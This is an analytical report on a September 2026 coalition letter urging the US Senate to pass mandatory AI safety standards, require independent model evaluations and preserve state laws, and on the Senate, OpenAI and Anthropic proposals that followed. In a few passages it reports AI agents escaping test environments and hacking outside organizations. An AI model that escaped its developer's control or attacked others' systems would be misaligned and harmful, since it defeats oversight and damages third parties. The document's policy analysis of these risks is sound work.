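# The September 2026 letter asking the US Senate for binding AI safety rules

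## The letter: its demands, its signers and their case

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and the other US senators about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They asked that any federal law on the subject empower the government to set mandatory safety standards, require independent evaluation of AI models, and let states add stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy and signed the letter, published the text. Thune was then negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

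The signers gave two reasons for urgency, a summer of "multi-agent AI incidents" and the accounts of several whistleblowers, but named no specific incident or whistleblower. The best-known incident took place in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and attacked another AI company, according to the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026). The best-known insider was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic the week before the letter and accused both companies of racing ahead irresponsibly, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

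A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually define it by the computing power or money used to train it, or by the developer's revenue, because those are easier to verify than capability. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human input. In a multi-agent incident, several agents act together. Blackburn writes, for example, that OpenAI's agents sent one another tens of thousands of messages. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developer authorized and the developer does not promptly notice or stop it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage, though each bill sets its own threshold. An existential risk is one that threatens the survival of humanity.

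On the day of the letter, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) reported that the House had only that week to act before a break that would last until after the November elections. A bill could still pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January, when unfinished bills lapse. The Senate's quickest route is unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. A single opponent can therefore force the sponsors to find floor time they may not have. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported on September 10 that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft. The draft was not public, so ordinary readers could not compare it with the signers' demands.

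### The three demands

The signers first ask that government, not the AI companies, set safety standards that are "mandatory, binding, and enforceable". They use these adjectives because a "standard" in American technology policy is often voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency within the Commerce Department, usually issues guidance that companies may adopt or ignore. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, treats this practice as a strength. A binding standard is a safety requirement that a law or an agency sets, with penalties for breaking it.

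Each leading developer writes its own safety framework, which states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to publish these frameworks. In its August blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state laws do not guarantee an adequate framework and that developers can revise their own commitments at will. If Congress met the first demand, a regulator would decide what counts as adequate, and a company that fell short would be breaking the law, not just its own commitments. Little would change on the day of enactment, because the signers want Congress to empower the government to set standards, and an agency would still have to write them.

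A duty of care, by contrast, is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm that does not list the precautions. Two days before the letter, Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that the Senate negotiators were discussing such a duty, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Reuters could not establish what would qualify as reasonable. The company would pick its precautions, and an official or a court would judge them afterwards. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the signers. A duty of care is mandatory and Congress could attach penalties to it, but the developer would still initially set its own rules, which is the arrangement the signers object to.

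Their second demand is for evaluations of advanced models that are "substantive, transparent, and independent". In an independent evaluation, people the developer does not control test the model or review the developer's practices. The signers also speak of auditing, the usual term for checking compliance with a rule. Much of today's outside testing rests on agreements. In a May letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited those that frontier developers had recently signed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, for evaluations before release. A company can decline to sign such an agreement or negotiate what the testers see. A legal mandate would remove the option to decline and, if Congress drafted it well, the ability to negotiate what testers see.

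The signers want this examination to happen before models are deployed "both internally and externally". Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, for instance to write code or run research, before any customer sees it. In its blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation applies the same obligations to internal use, arguing that models can cross dangerous capability thresholds there first. The July incident partly supports this argument. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late, and an evaluation of the finished model might have too. The signers ask for evaluation of "AI development" as well as of models, but that phrase would cover a case like July's only if it included how a company runs its own experiments.

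The third demand concerns preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress can set a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, a standard that they may not exceed. For example, if federal law gave developers fifteen days to report a serious safety incident and a state law gave them three, a floor would leave the state's deadline in force, while a ceiling would void it. The signers want a strong floor, which would keep the laws of California, New York and Illinois in force and let other states pass tougher ones. According to Reuters, part of the Senate measure would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on certain model risks.

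The letter takes a firmer line on state authority than one of its signers, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had proposed that summer. The group's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepted narrow preemption if the federal law was strong enough, confined to functions such as catastrophic-risk testing and the accreditation of evaluators. It wanted states to remain free to regulate outside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which are the September letter's main subjects. The August blueprint moved closer to making federal law only a minimum. Under it, a company that obeyed the federal rule would satisfy a state rule only where the federal one covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. The letter's signers ask for state authority without exceptions, but they also warn Congress against trading strong state laws for "weaker federal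 standards". That wording keeps some of the earlier flexibility, because a negotiator could answer that the federal standards on offer are stronger.

### What the signers left open

The signers describe their demands as a "minimum threshold" for a federal law on frontier AI. They mention whistleblower protections and additional safety requirements for children's use of chatbots as deserving attention, but leave both out of the minimum. Leaving out whistleblower protections is curious, since whistleblowers are half of the signers' stated reason for writing. The exclusion of child safety is easier to explain, since separate bills address it.

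They also specify no agency to write the standards, no capability level at which a model becomes subject to them, and no penalty for companies that break them. The coalition as a whole endorsed no bill, although several were in circulation. WLRN listed the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill for audits by organizations that the Commerce Department would license, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the Kill Switch Act in July. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the day before the letter that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on another bill.

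The August blueprint shows how one signer would fill the gaps. It would cover a developer only if the company had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation) and had also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. That catches a handful of firms. Each would need a framework that addressed five kinds of risk:

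- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive hacking
- the automation of AI research itself
- large-scale manipulation
- autonomy, which includes loss of control

The regulator might be the Commerce Department or several agencies. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court to extend it. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Even this document gives no figure for fines. The other nineteen organizations did not adopt it when they signed the letter.

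Because the letter leaves so much open, Congress could give an agency a standard-setting power that the agency never uses, or fix a threshold so high that it covers nobody, and still claim to have met the wording of the first demand. The letter is more useful for ruling bills out. A bill clearly fails if it lets companies define their own obligations, makes audits optional or forbids stricter state laws, and a senator's aide could check for those provisions in a few minutes.

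### Who signed, and why they could agree

Eight of the twenty organizations work mainly on AI: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project and, judging by its name, Humans in Control. Nine work more broadly on consumer protection, democratic reform or economic policy: Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Public Knowledge, Common Cause, Issue One, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, the Tech Oversight Project and CommonDefense.us, a veterans' organization. Public Citizen dates from 1971 and has more than a million members and supporters, its technology advocate J.B. Branch (2025) told a House committee in *Enabling 21st Century AI*. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us campaign for the safety of children and young people online. The Institute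 for Family Studies is a conservative research group with little in common politically with most of the other signers.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a lead sponsor of the state's frontier AI law, is the only elected official among the five individuals. Two weeks before the letter, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) said they expected the technology to advance faster than government could act, and so called on the AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification. They added that such an agreement would not be a substitute for legislation. Malo Bourgon is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superhuman AI for many years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is from the AI Futures Project, which publishes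 forecasts of AI progress. Girish Sastry is from Guidelight. Alexander Turner gave no affiliation and described himself as an AI researcher.

Some signers think that AI may end human life, while others came to the subject through data privacy, campaign finance or teenagers' use of social media. They agree that a developer should not judge alone when a model is too dangerous to run. Some hold this view because they fear extinction, and consumer advocates hold it because they have dealt with companies whose products hurt their customers. The signers reflect the advocates' experience when they write that AI companies have released products that endanger users, a charge that fits chatbots better than runaway agents. Child safety groups have a direct interest in the third demand because they have won many of their protections in state legislatures. Because the letter sets a minimum, nobody had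 to give up a larger ambition to sign it.

A letter from the previous week shows roughly where the agreement ends. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump to publish the confidential framework under which his administration reviews frontier models. Eight of the organizations that signed the September 16 letter to the Senate took part, counting Demand Progress and its sister group Demand Progress Action as one. So did Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favor free markets and light regulation and did not sign the Senate letter. They may have had their own reasons, or nobody may have asked them, but plausibly some groups that support openness about government power would not support binding rules for companies.

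### The argument

Stripped of its rhetoric, the signers' case runs as follows.

1. The most advanced AI systems present substantial catastrophic risks, and plausibly existential ones.
2. AI companies have endangered users and have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents, so that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies keep their own safety commitments.
3. Voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow.
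4. Government must therefore set the rules, and independent evaluators must check that developers follow them.

The signers offer only the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers as evidence that the risk is serious. The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can get out of a test environment and break into other people's computers. They are much weaker evidence that AI could kill people in large numbers, and for that claim the signers rely on the judgment of insiders. According to The Straits Times, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. His estimate is informed and frightening, but it is an opinion rather than a measurement. The signers' claim that the danger "should now be clear" goes further than their evidence supports.

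The signers give no example to support their charge of secrecy. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already claimed in similarly general terms that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Companies have made some problems public. By Blackburn's account, Anthropic itself disclosed that three of its models had reached the open internet during tests and hacked three organizations. Such disclosures are consistent with the signers' claim that companies have not been "fully transparent". But the signers exaggerate in saying that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do, since three states require developers to publish safety frameworks. Examples of secrecy are hard to give partly because nobody outside a company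 can list the incidents it has kept to itself. That is a fair reason to make reporting compulsory, but it does not show what, if anything, the companies have hidden.

The signers' strongest argument concerns voluntary commitments. If a company can rewrite its promise, outsiders get only what the company chooses to give them, however honest its managers are. This argument does not depend on evidence from the summer.

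The signers' distrust of the companies justifies government-written standards only with two more premises, and the signers supply neither. The first is that lighter obligations would not be enough. Hawley shares their distrust, and at a hearing on September 30 he said "no to them writing the regulations", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. But he proposed making companies liable for the damage their agents cause, without an agency rulebook. The second premise is that government can write good standards. In the August announcement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (Rocco, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*), the group's president, Brad Carson, points to carmakers, banks and drug companies, which all live under clear federal rules. The comparison shows that such regulation is ordinary, but it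 leaves open whether regulators know enough about frontier models to regulate them as they do cars. The signers' trust in officials also has limits. Eight of their organizations had complained a week before the letter that the administration was reviewing models under a framework it kept from the public.

The third demand is better understood as a safeguard in case Congress passes a weak law or an agency enforces a good one badly. It hardly follows from this argument, because there would be less need for state standards if federal ones were sure to be good. The coalition's history explains why its members would want a safeguard.

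### How the demands changed

The letter joins two older campaigns. One, for federal testing of AI models, began in partnership with the industry. In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led more than sixty companies, nonprofits and universities in asking Congress to authorize the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST that later became CAISI (ITI and ARI 2024). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. In ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson said he wanted the government to lead on "voluntary standards and testing". Nobody proposed requiring companies to hand over their models. Congress was slow to act even on this limited request. In February 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI was still urging it to put federal standards and testing infrastructure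 into law, in a statement circulated by Senator Young's office (2026).

The other campaign was defensive, and it brought in the consumer and family groups. In June 2025 Congress was considering a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI safety laws for ten years. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Americans for Responsible Innovation and others gathered more than 60,000 names against it, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). At the end of the month over 130 organizations wrote to Congress about a revised version, which MacKenzie's *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium* attributes to Cruz and Blackburn. Fifteen months later Cruz was negotiating the Senate's AI safety bill. The ban failed by 99 votes to 1, and House leaders next tried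 to attach one to the annual defense bill, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*.

By February 2026, defenders of state law had begun to say what they wanted from the federal government. MacKenzie, in *On Section 230 Anniversary, Coalition Warns Against AI Law Preemption*, describes a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation led with the Institute for Family Studies. The signers argued that broad preemption would give AI companies protection similar to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. In the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners asked Congress for "strong baseline protections" that left states able to act, which amounts to a federal floor, but they did not say what that floor should contain. Carson gave the Senate Commerce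 Committee the same warning in March, according to MacKenzie, in *ARI President Brad Carson Urges Congress Not to Repeat Section 230's Mistakes*.

A new model prompted the turn from voluntary to mandatory testing that spring. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Trump, arguing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was such an advance in capability that oversight led by developers was no longer enough. Consumer groups made a similar complaint in June, when Demand Progress convened more than 130 organizations against the Great American AI Act, a House draft that would have restricted state regulation (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*). In their text, which Check My Ads published as *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, the groups objected that the draft would not make a single company keep a dangerous product off the market. Americans for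 Responsible Innovation did not sign it. Of the groups that work mainly on AI safety and later signed the September letter, only the Alliance for Secure AI had signed the June text.

| Letter | Request on safety rules | Request on state laws | Signers shared with September 16, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Authorize a federal institute for research and testing | None | 5 |
| June 2025 | None | Drop the ban on state AI laws | 11 |
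| February 2026 | "Strong baseline protections", without detail | No broad preemption | 11 |
| June 2026 | A strong federal floor | No ceiling; reject the House draft | 8 |
| September 16, 2026 | Mandatory government standards and mandatory independent evaluation | A strong floor that states may exceed | 20 |

(The counts cover organizations only and treat renamed and sister groups as one.)

In two years, the AI safety groups lost their industry partners and gained consumer groups. The industry's position also changed. By September 9, 2026, OpenAI, which had signed a letter about a testing institute in 2024, was calling for mandatory national safety requirements, The Straits Times reports. The dispute had narrowed from whether Congress should impose anything on AI companies to who would write the requirements, who would check them and whether states could go further.

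The letter drew little attention. Americans for Responsible Innovation had issued press releases for its letters of October 2024, June 2025 and February 2026, but it appears to have issued none for this one, and no press coverage or public reply from Thune or Schumer had come to light by early December. Other AI news may have overshadowed it. WLRN reports that in the days before the letter, the heads of several leading AI companies had backed a slower pace of development and Trump had called talk of an AI takeover a "hoax". *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws* (Steele, 2026) reports that on September 24 nearly half of the country's state attorneys general made the same case with more formal authority, urging Congress to regulate the AI industry at once and to leave state laws alone.

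## The case for one national standard: the Senate negotiators and the AI companies

Thune already thought Congress should legislate on catastrophic AI risk. Two days before the letter, he told reporters that lawmakers could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting the country in the AI race, Reuters reported. The bill he was negotiating would have placed a duty of care on developers, given federal judges a say when the government blocked a model, and replaced some state rules with a national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted federal rules, and each published or circulated its own proposal.

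### The Senate draft

The text of Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill had not become public by early December. Outsiders know its contents mainly from unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists quoted in two Reuters reports, on September 11 (carried by CNA) and September 14. The senators were still negotiating every provision.

The central provision, a duty of care, would require developers to design their most capable models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company had taken reasonable steps, and could also send government auditors to test its products. The auditing power would partly meet the signers' demand for independent evaluation, but they want evaluation to be compulsory, and a secretary could choose never to use the power.

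A duty of care has an advantage over detailed rules when a technology changes every few months. An agency can take years to write a detailed rule, and the precautions in it may be obsolete by then, whereas a duty to act reasonably can grow stricter as developers learn what works. In other industries, however, courts have worked out what such duties require by ruling on one accident after another. With catastrophic risks, there are few accidents to learn from, and the first bad one may be the disaster Congress wanted to prevent. The secretary's power to demand proof in advance would help only if someone decided what the proof had to show, which would amount to setting a standard.

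The negotiators were also "aiming" to let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to CNA, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have. If the government can act first and leave the company to sue, a suspect model may stay off the market while the judge deliberates, whereas if the government must first persuade a judge, the model stays in use until it does. Reuters' sources described a right to challenge, which suggests that the government would act before any judge ruled. Anthropic later proposed that the government should have to persuade a judge before acting.

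The draft would have preempted state laws on "certain risks", and one aide gave the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Cruz similarly said the whole bill was meant to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". The kind of event that prompted the signers to write, an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, fits neither description. If Cruz's summary was complete, the bill would have done little about loss of control, though it might also have left the states free to regulate that risk.

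Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who was reviewing the bill, called it "well-intentioned" but said much of it dealt with disclosing incidents after they happened, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. His description is hard to reconcile with the duty of care and the blocking power that Reuters reported. He may have seen a different draft or doubted that those provisions would survive.

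### Cruz's reasons

Cruz gave his reasons on the Senate floor on September 29, when he objected to Warner's own AI safety bill. He argued that it would give a federal agency too much power, said he preferred to rely on independent judges, and complained about the patchwork of state laws.

He had long complained about state laws. He had pushed for the proposed 2025 ban on enforcing them, and Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* described his aim as giving American AI an edge over foreign adversaries such as China. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, which suggested that it would not displace state laws without putting something in their place, so a safety bill was probably his best remaining chance of preemption. His concern about catastrophic risk may be sincere, but this history helps explain why Democrats were so wary of the preemption clause.

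The case for having judges rather than agency officials decide whether to stop an AI model rests on a fear of political misuse. The head of an agency usually answers to the president, while a federal judge has life tenure. The fear has some basis. On June 12 federal export restrictions forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models, and it did not restore access until July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A government that can do that on its own authority could also use a safety law to punish a company it dislikes. But few judges know much about AI models, and they apply whatever test Congress gives them, so Congress would still have to say how dangerous a model must be before anyone can stop it.

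### OpenAI's case for acting quickly

OpenAI cared most about speed. On September 9, its chief global affairs officer called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). That day the company also emailed congressional offices asking them to "act now", according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

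Lehane wanted mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, including common testing, independent assessment, incident reports and stronger security. He conceded that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for frontier risks, and wanted democratically accountable standards instead. These proposals are close to the signers' first two demands. But OpenAI expected to support any bill that "materially raises the safety bar", even one it would have designed differently, while the signers set a minimum.

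His position on state laws is less clear. OpenAI promotes what it calls reverse federalism, in which states copy one another's frontier safety laws until these amount to a national standard, which Congress then writes into federal law. In September Lehane endorsed four California bills, including some that the company had previously declined to support, and said that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acted. He did not say what should happen to state laws after that. He had given a clearer hint in July, when he looked forward in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) to a "single national frontier safety regime" and warned that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to enforce and would divert money from safety, especially at start-ups.

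The warning about start-ups is weak, because Lehane himself wants frontier rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. If states did the same, start-ups would have nothing to comply with, and OpenAI can afford to obey several laws at once. His argument about expertise is better. States lack the classified information and specialists needed to test for national security risks, so the federal government should run those tests. But that does not justify barring states from requiring fuller disclosure or faster incident reports, which need neither classified information nor such specialists.

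### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it among a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the confidential draft and published it on October 16. Developers would have to maintain safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Independent evaluators registered with the department would examine the companies and their models. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

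To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that the model posed "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. No other agency or official could suspend a model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

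The figures of 50 people and $1 billion mirror California law, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for. Anthropic used them differently. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) had recommended a definition in line with California's, under which a risk need only be "foreseeable and material", but the October draft made the government wait until the risk was imminent. July's attack by OpenAI's agents caused no mass casualties and no damage in the billions, so the department could have used it in court only as evidence that something far worse was about to happen.

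Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety and civil-rights laws. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would also never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Anthropic therefore met part of one of the signers' three demands. Evaluation would be mandatory, but evaluators would certify themselves and the companies could pay them.

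Encode AI, which signed the letter, gave one of the angriest responses. The newsletter thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduced a long statement by Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does. State courts have a general power to order a defendant to stop dangerous conduct. Calvin argued that the draft would remove that power over frontier models and give the federal government a substitute that it could hardly ever use. He also pointed out that the draft would require the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but did not mention the harm from leaving it in use. How much protection the public would lose depends on whether a state court would ever be willing to halt a frontier model. Still, the asymmetry Calvin identified is real, and Anthropic could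 fix it with one sentence.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was more favorable, calling the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and praising its provisions on auditors' access to information. He also thought weak shutdown powers made some sense if one did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. But he thought the government should license evaluators, because otherwise they would compete to offer the laboratories the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

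Anthropic had warned of this danger, which it called "evaluator shopping", in its June framework. It suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators, rate them and perhaps assign the best ones at random. It also listed ways to act before a catastrophe was imminent, such as barring a developer from releasing further models until it completed a required evaluation. It presented these as options rather than firm recommendations. It was firmer on preemption, writing that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Bores, the New York legislator who signed the letter, argued that the October draft failed this test, and he seems to be right, judging by the draft's evaluator and blocking provisions. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless said that the bill was in line with the framework, according to The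 News International, and called its policies "sensible".

As a compromise on the role of judges, the framework also let the government impose a temporary remedy when a catastrophe was imminent, but the remedy would lapse if a court did not uphold it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the letter, proposed a similar measure in August, a 72-hour emergency order. It and Anthropic, one of the companies the signers want regulated, had therefore nearly agreed on emergency powers before Anthropic retreated.

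After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Lau and colleagues report that he also promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. None of the reports of his reply mentions a commitment to licensed evaluators or to an agency with the power to write standards.

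### How the talks stalled

On September 10 Gold reported that the senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. People close to the negotiations believed it was the only realistic chance of passing an AI safety law before the midterms, and said Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated it, according to LaCasse. The resignation can at most have hastened the bill, because Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to The Korea Times. The bill also built on a measure that he and Klobuchar had steered through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

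Within a day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had said on social media that she opposed a light-touch law, and that she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. On September 15, the day before the letter, she called on the Senate floor for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards", demands close to those of the signers. She was not part of the negotiations at that point, but Cruz needed bipartisan support in the committee where she led the Democrats.

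Republicans also had doubts. Trump said on September 14 that the government already had adequate powers over AI companies, which Reuters took as an indication that he would not sign new rules. The next day, Thune wondered aloud whether the bill would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, said he saw nothing ready for a vote. Thune met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the Capitol on September 28, according to CBS News' *Trump, Johnson to meet with AI execs at White House*.

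By the following morning the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. Any markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election, which he said frustrated him. On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

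On November 3 the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, and someone worried about electricity prices could have given the same answer as someone worried about runaway agents. A September AP-NORC poll is better evidence of opinion on AI itself. It found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to CityNews' *Beyond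 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

By early December the lame-duck session had produced no AI safety law and no sign of the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill. A scandal over the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had turned attention to chip exports, and lawmakers were trying to add new limits on them to the annual defense bill. On December 4 CityNews reported that Congress had no clear consensus on the core ideas for AI legislation and had not agreed on preemption. The most promising movement was in the House. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the Frontier Act, was rewriting it to preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. That would make it a federal floor, as the signers want. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet accepted the changes.

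### Whether to accept a weaker law

The signers warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weak federal ones, but Lehane wrote that waiting too long was a greater risk than taking an imperfect first step. In August, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) had similarly urged Congress not to let the dispute over preemption derail a law the country needed.

The answer depends mostly on what the weak law would take away. If Congress required only incident reports and left state laws alone, the public would gain a little and lose nothing, and Congress could add to the law later. The main danger would be that lawmakers who have just passed an AI bill may feel they have dealt with AI. If the law also voided state rules, the public could be worse off immediately. And if it gave no agency the power to tighten the rules, only another act of Congress could repair the damage. Nat Purser of AVERI,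 an institute that supports mandatory AI audits, told Hashim's publication that a Congress that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

LawAI took a similar position in June, when it assessed the Great American AI Act, the House draft that Demand Progress and its allies opposed. It thought that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Time limits can also reduce the damage from preemption. The original Frontier Act would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, after which the states could have acted again unless the companies had persuaded Congress to extend the ban.

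Time is also the best argument for compromise. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help as early as next year, according to Hashim. If Clark is even roughly right, a mediocre law now could be more useful than a good one in 2029. Even after the midterms, the Democrats will have only 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Signers who insist on all their minimum demands may have to wait more than two years.

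Yet Trump's opposition also undermines the case for having compromised in September. He had suggested that he would not sign any new AI rules, so even a weak bill would probably have failed. The signers lost little by holding out, and the election improved their position. Schumer, one of the two leaders they wrote to, will lead the new Senate majority, and Cantwell is in line to take over Cruz's committee. State laws remain in place, so waiting is less dangerous than it would be with no rules at all.

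The signers were right, on this evidence, to refuse the kind of bargain Anthropic offered in October, but their decision to treat all three demands as a minimum is harder to defend. A bill with an enforceable duty of care, government auditors and no preemption might fall short of the letter's terms, because no agency would write the standards. A coalition that held strictly to its minimum would have to oppose that bill, even though it would improve on current law and take nothing from the states.

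## The case for voluntary commitments and existing law

In September, President Trump and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, saw no need for any new mandate, or at least not yet. Trump thought the government already had enough power over AI companies, and Paul thought Congress did not understand the technology well enough to regulate it. OpenAI gave their position some support that month by taking two steps that no federal law required. It paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and announced three days later that it would not release its newest one, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

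### The arguments against a new mandate

On September 14 Trump wrote on social media that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. Two weeks later he told Time magazine that the Justice Department and the FBI were his "guardrail" and that companies should police their own conduct, according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026).

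There are reasonable arguments for relying on voluntary commitments and existing law. Hacking and fraud are crimes whatever tool the culprit uses, and people who suffer harm can sue. A company that expects harm to lead to prosecution or lawsuits has good reason to be careful, and it can choose its precautions without waiting for an agency to approve them. Even with no new federal law, Florida was already trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

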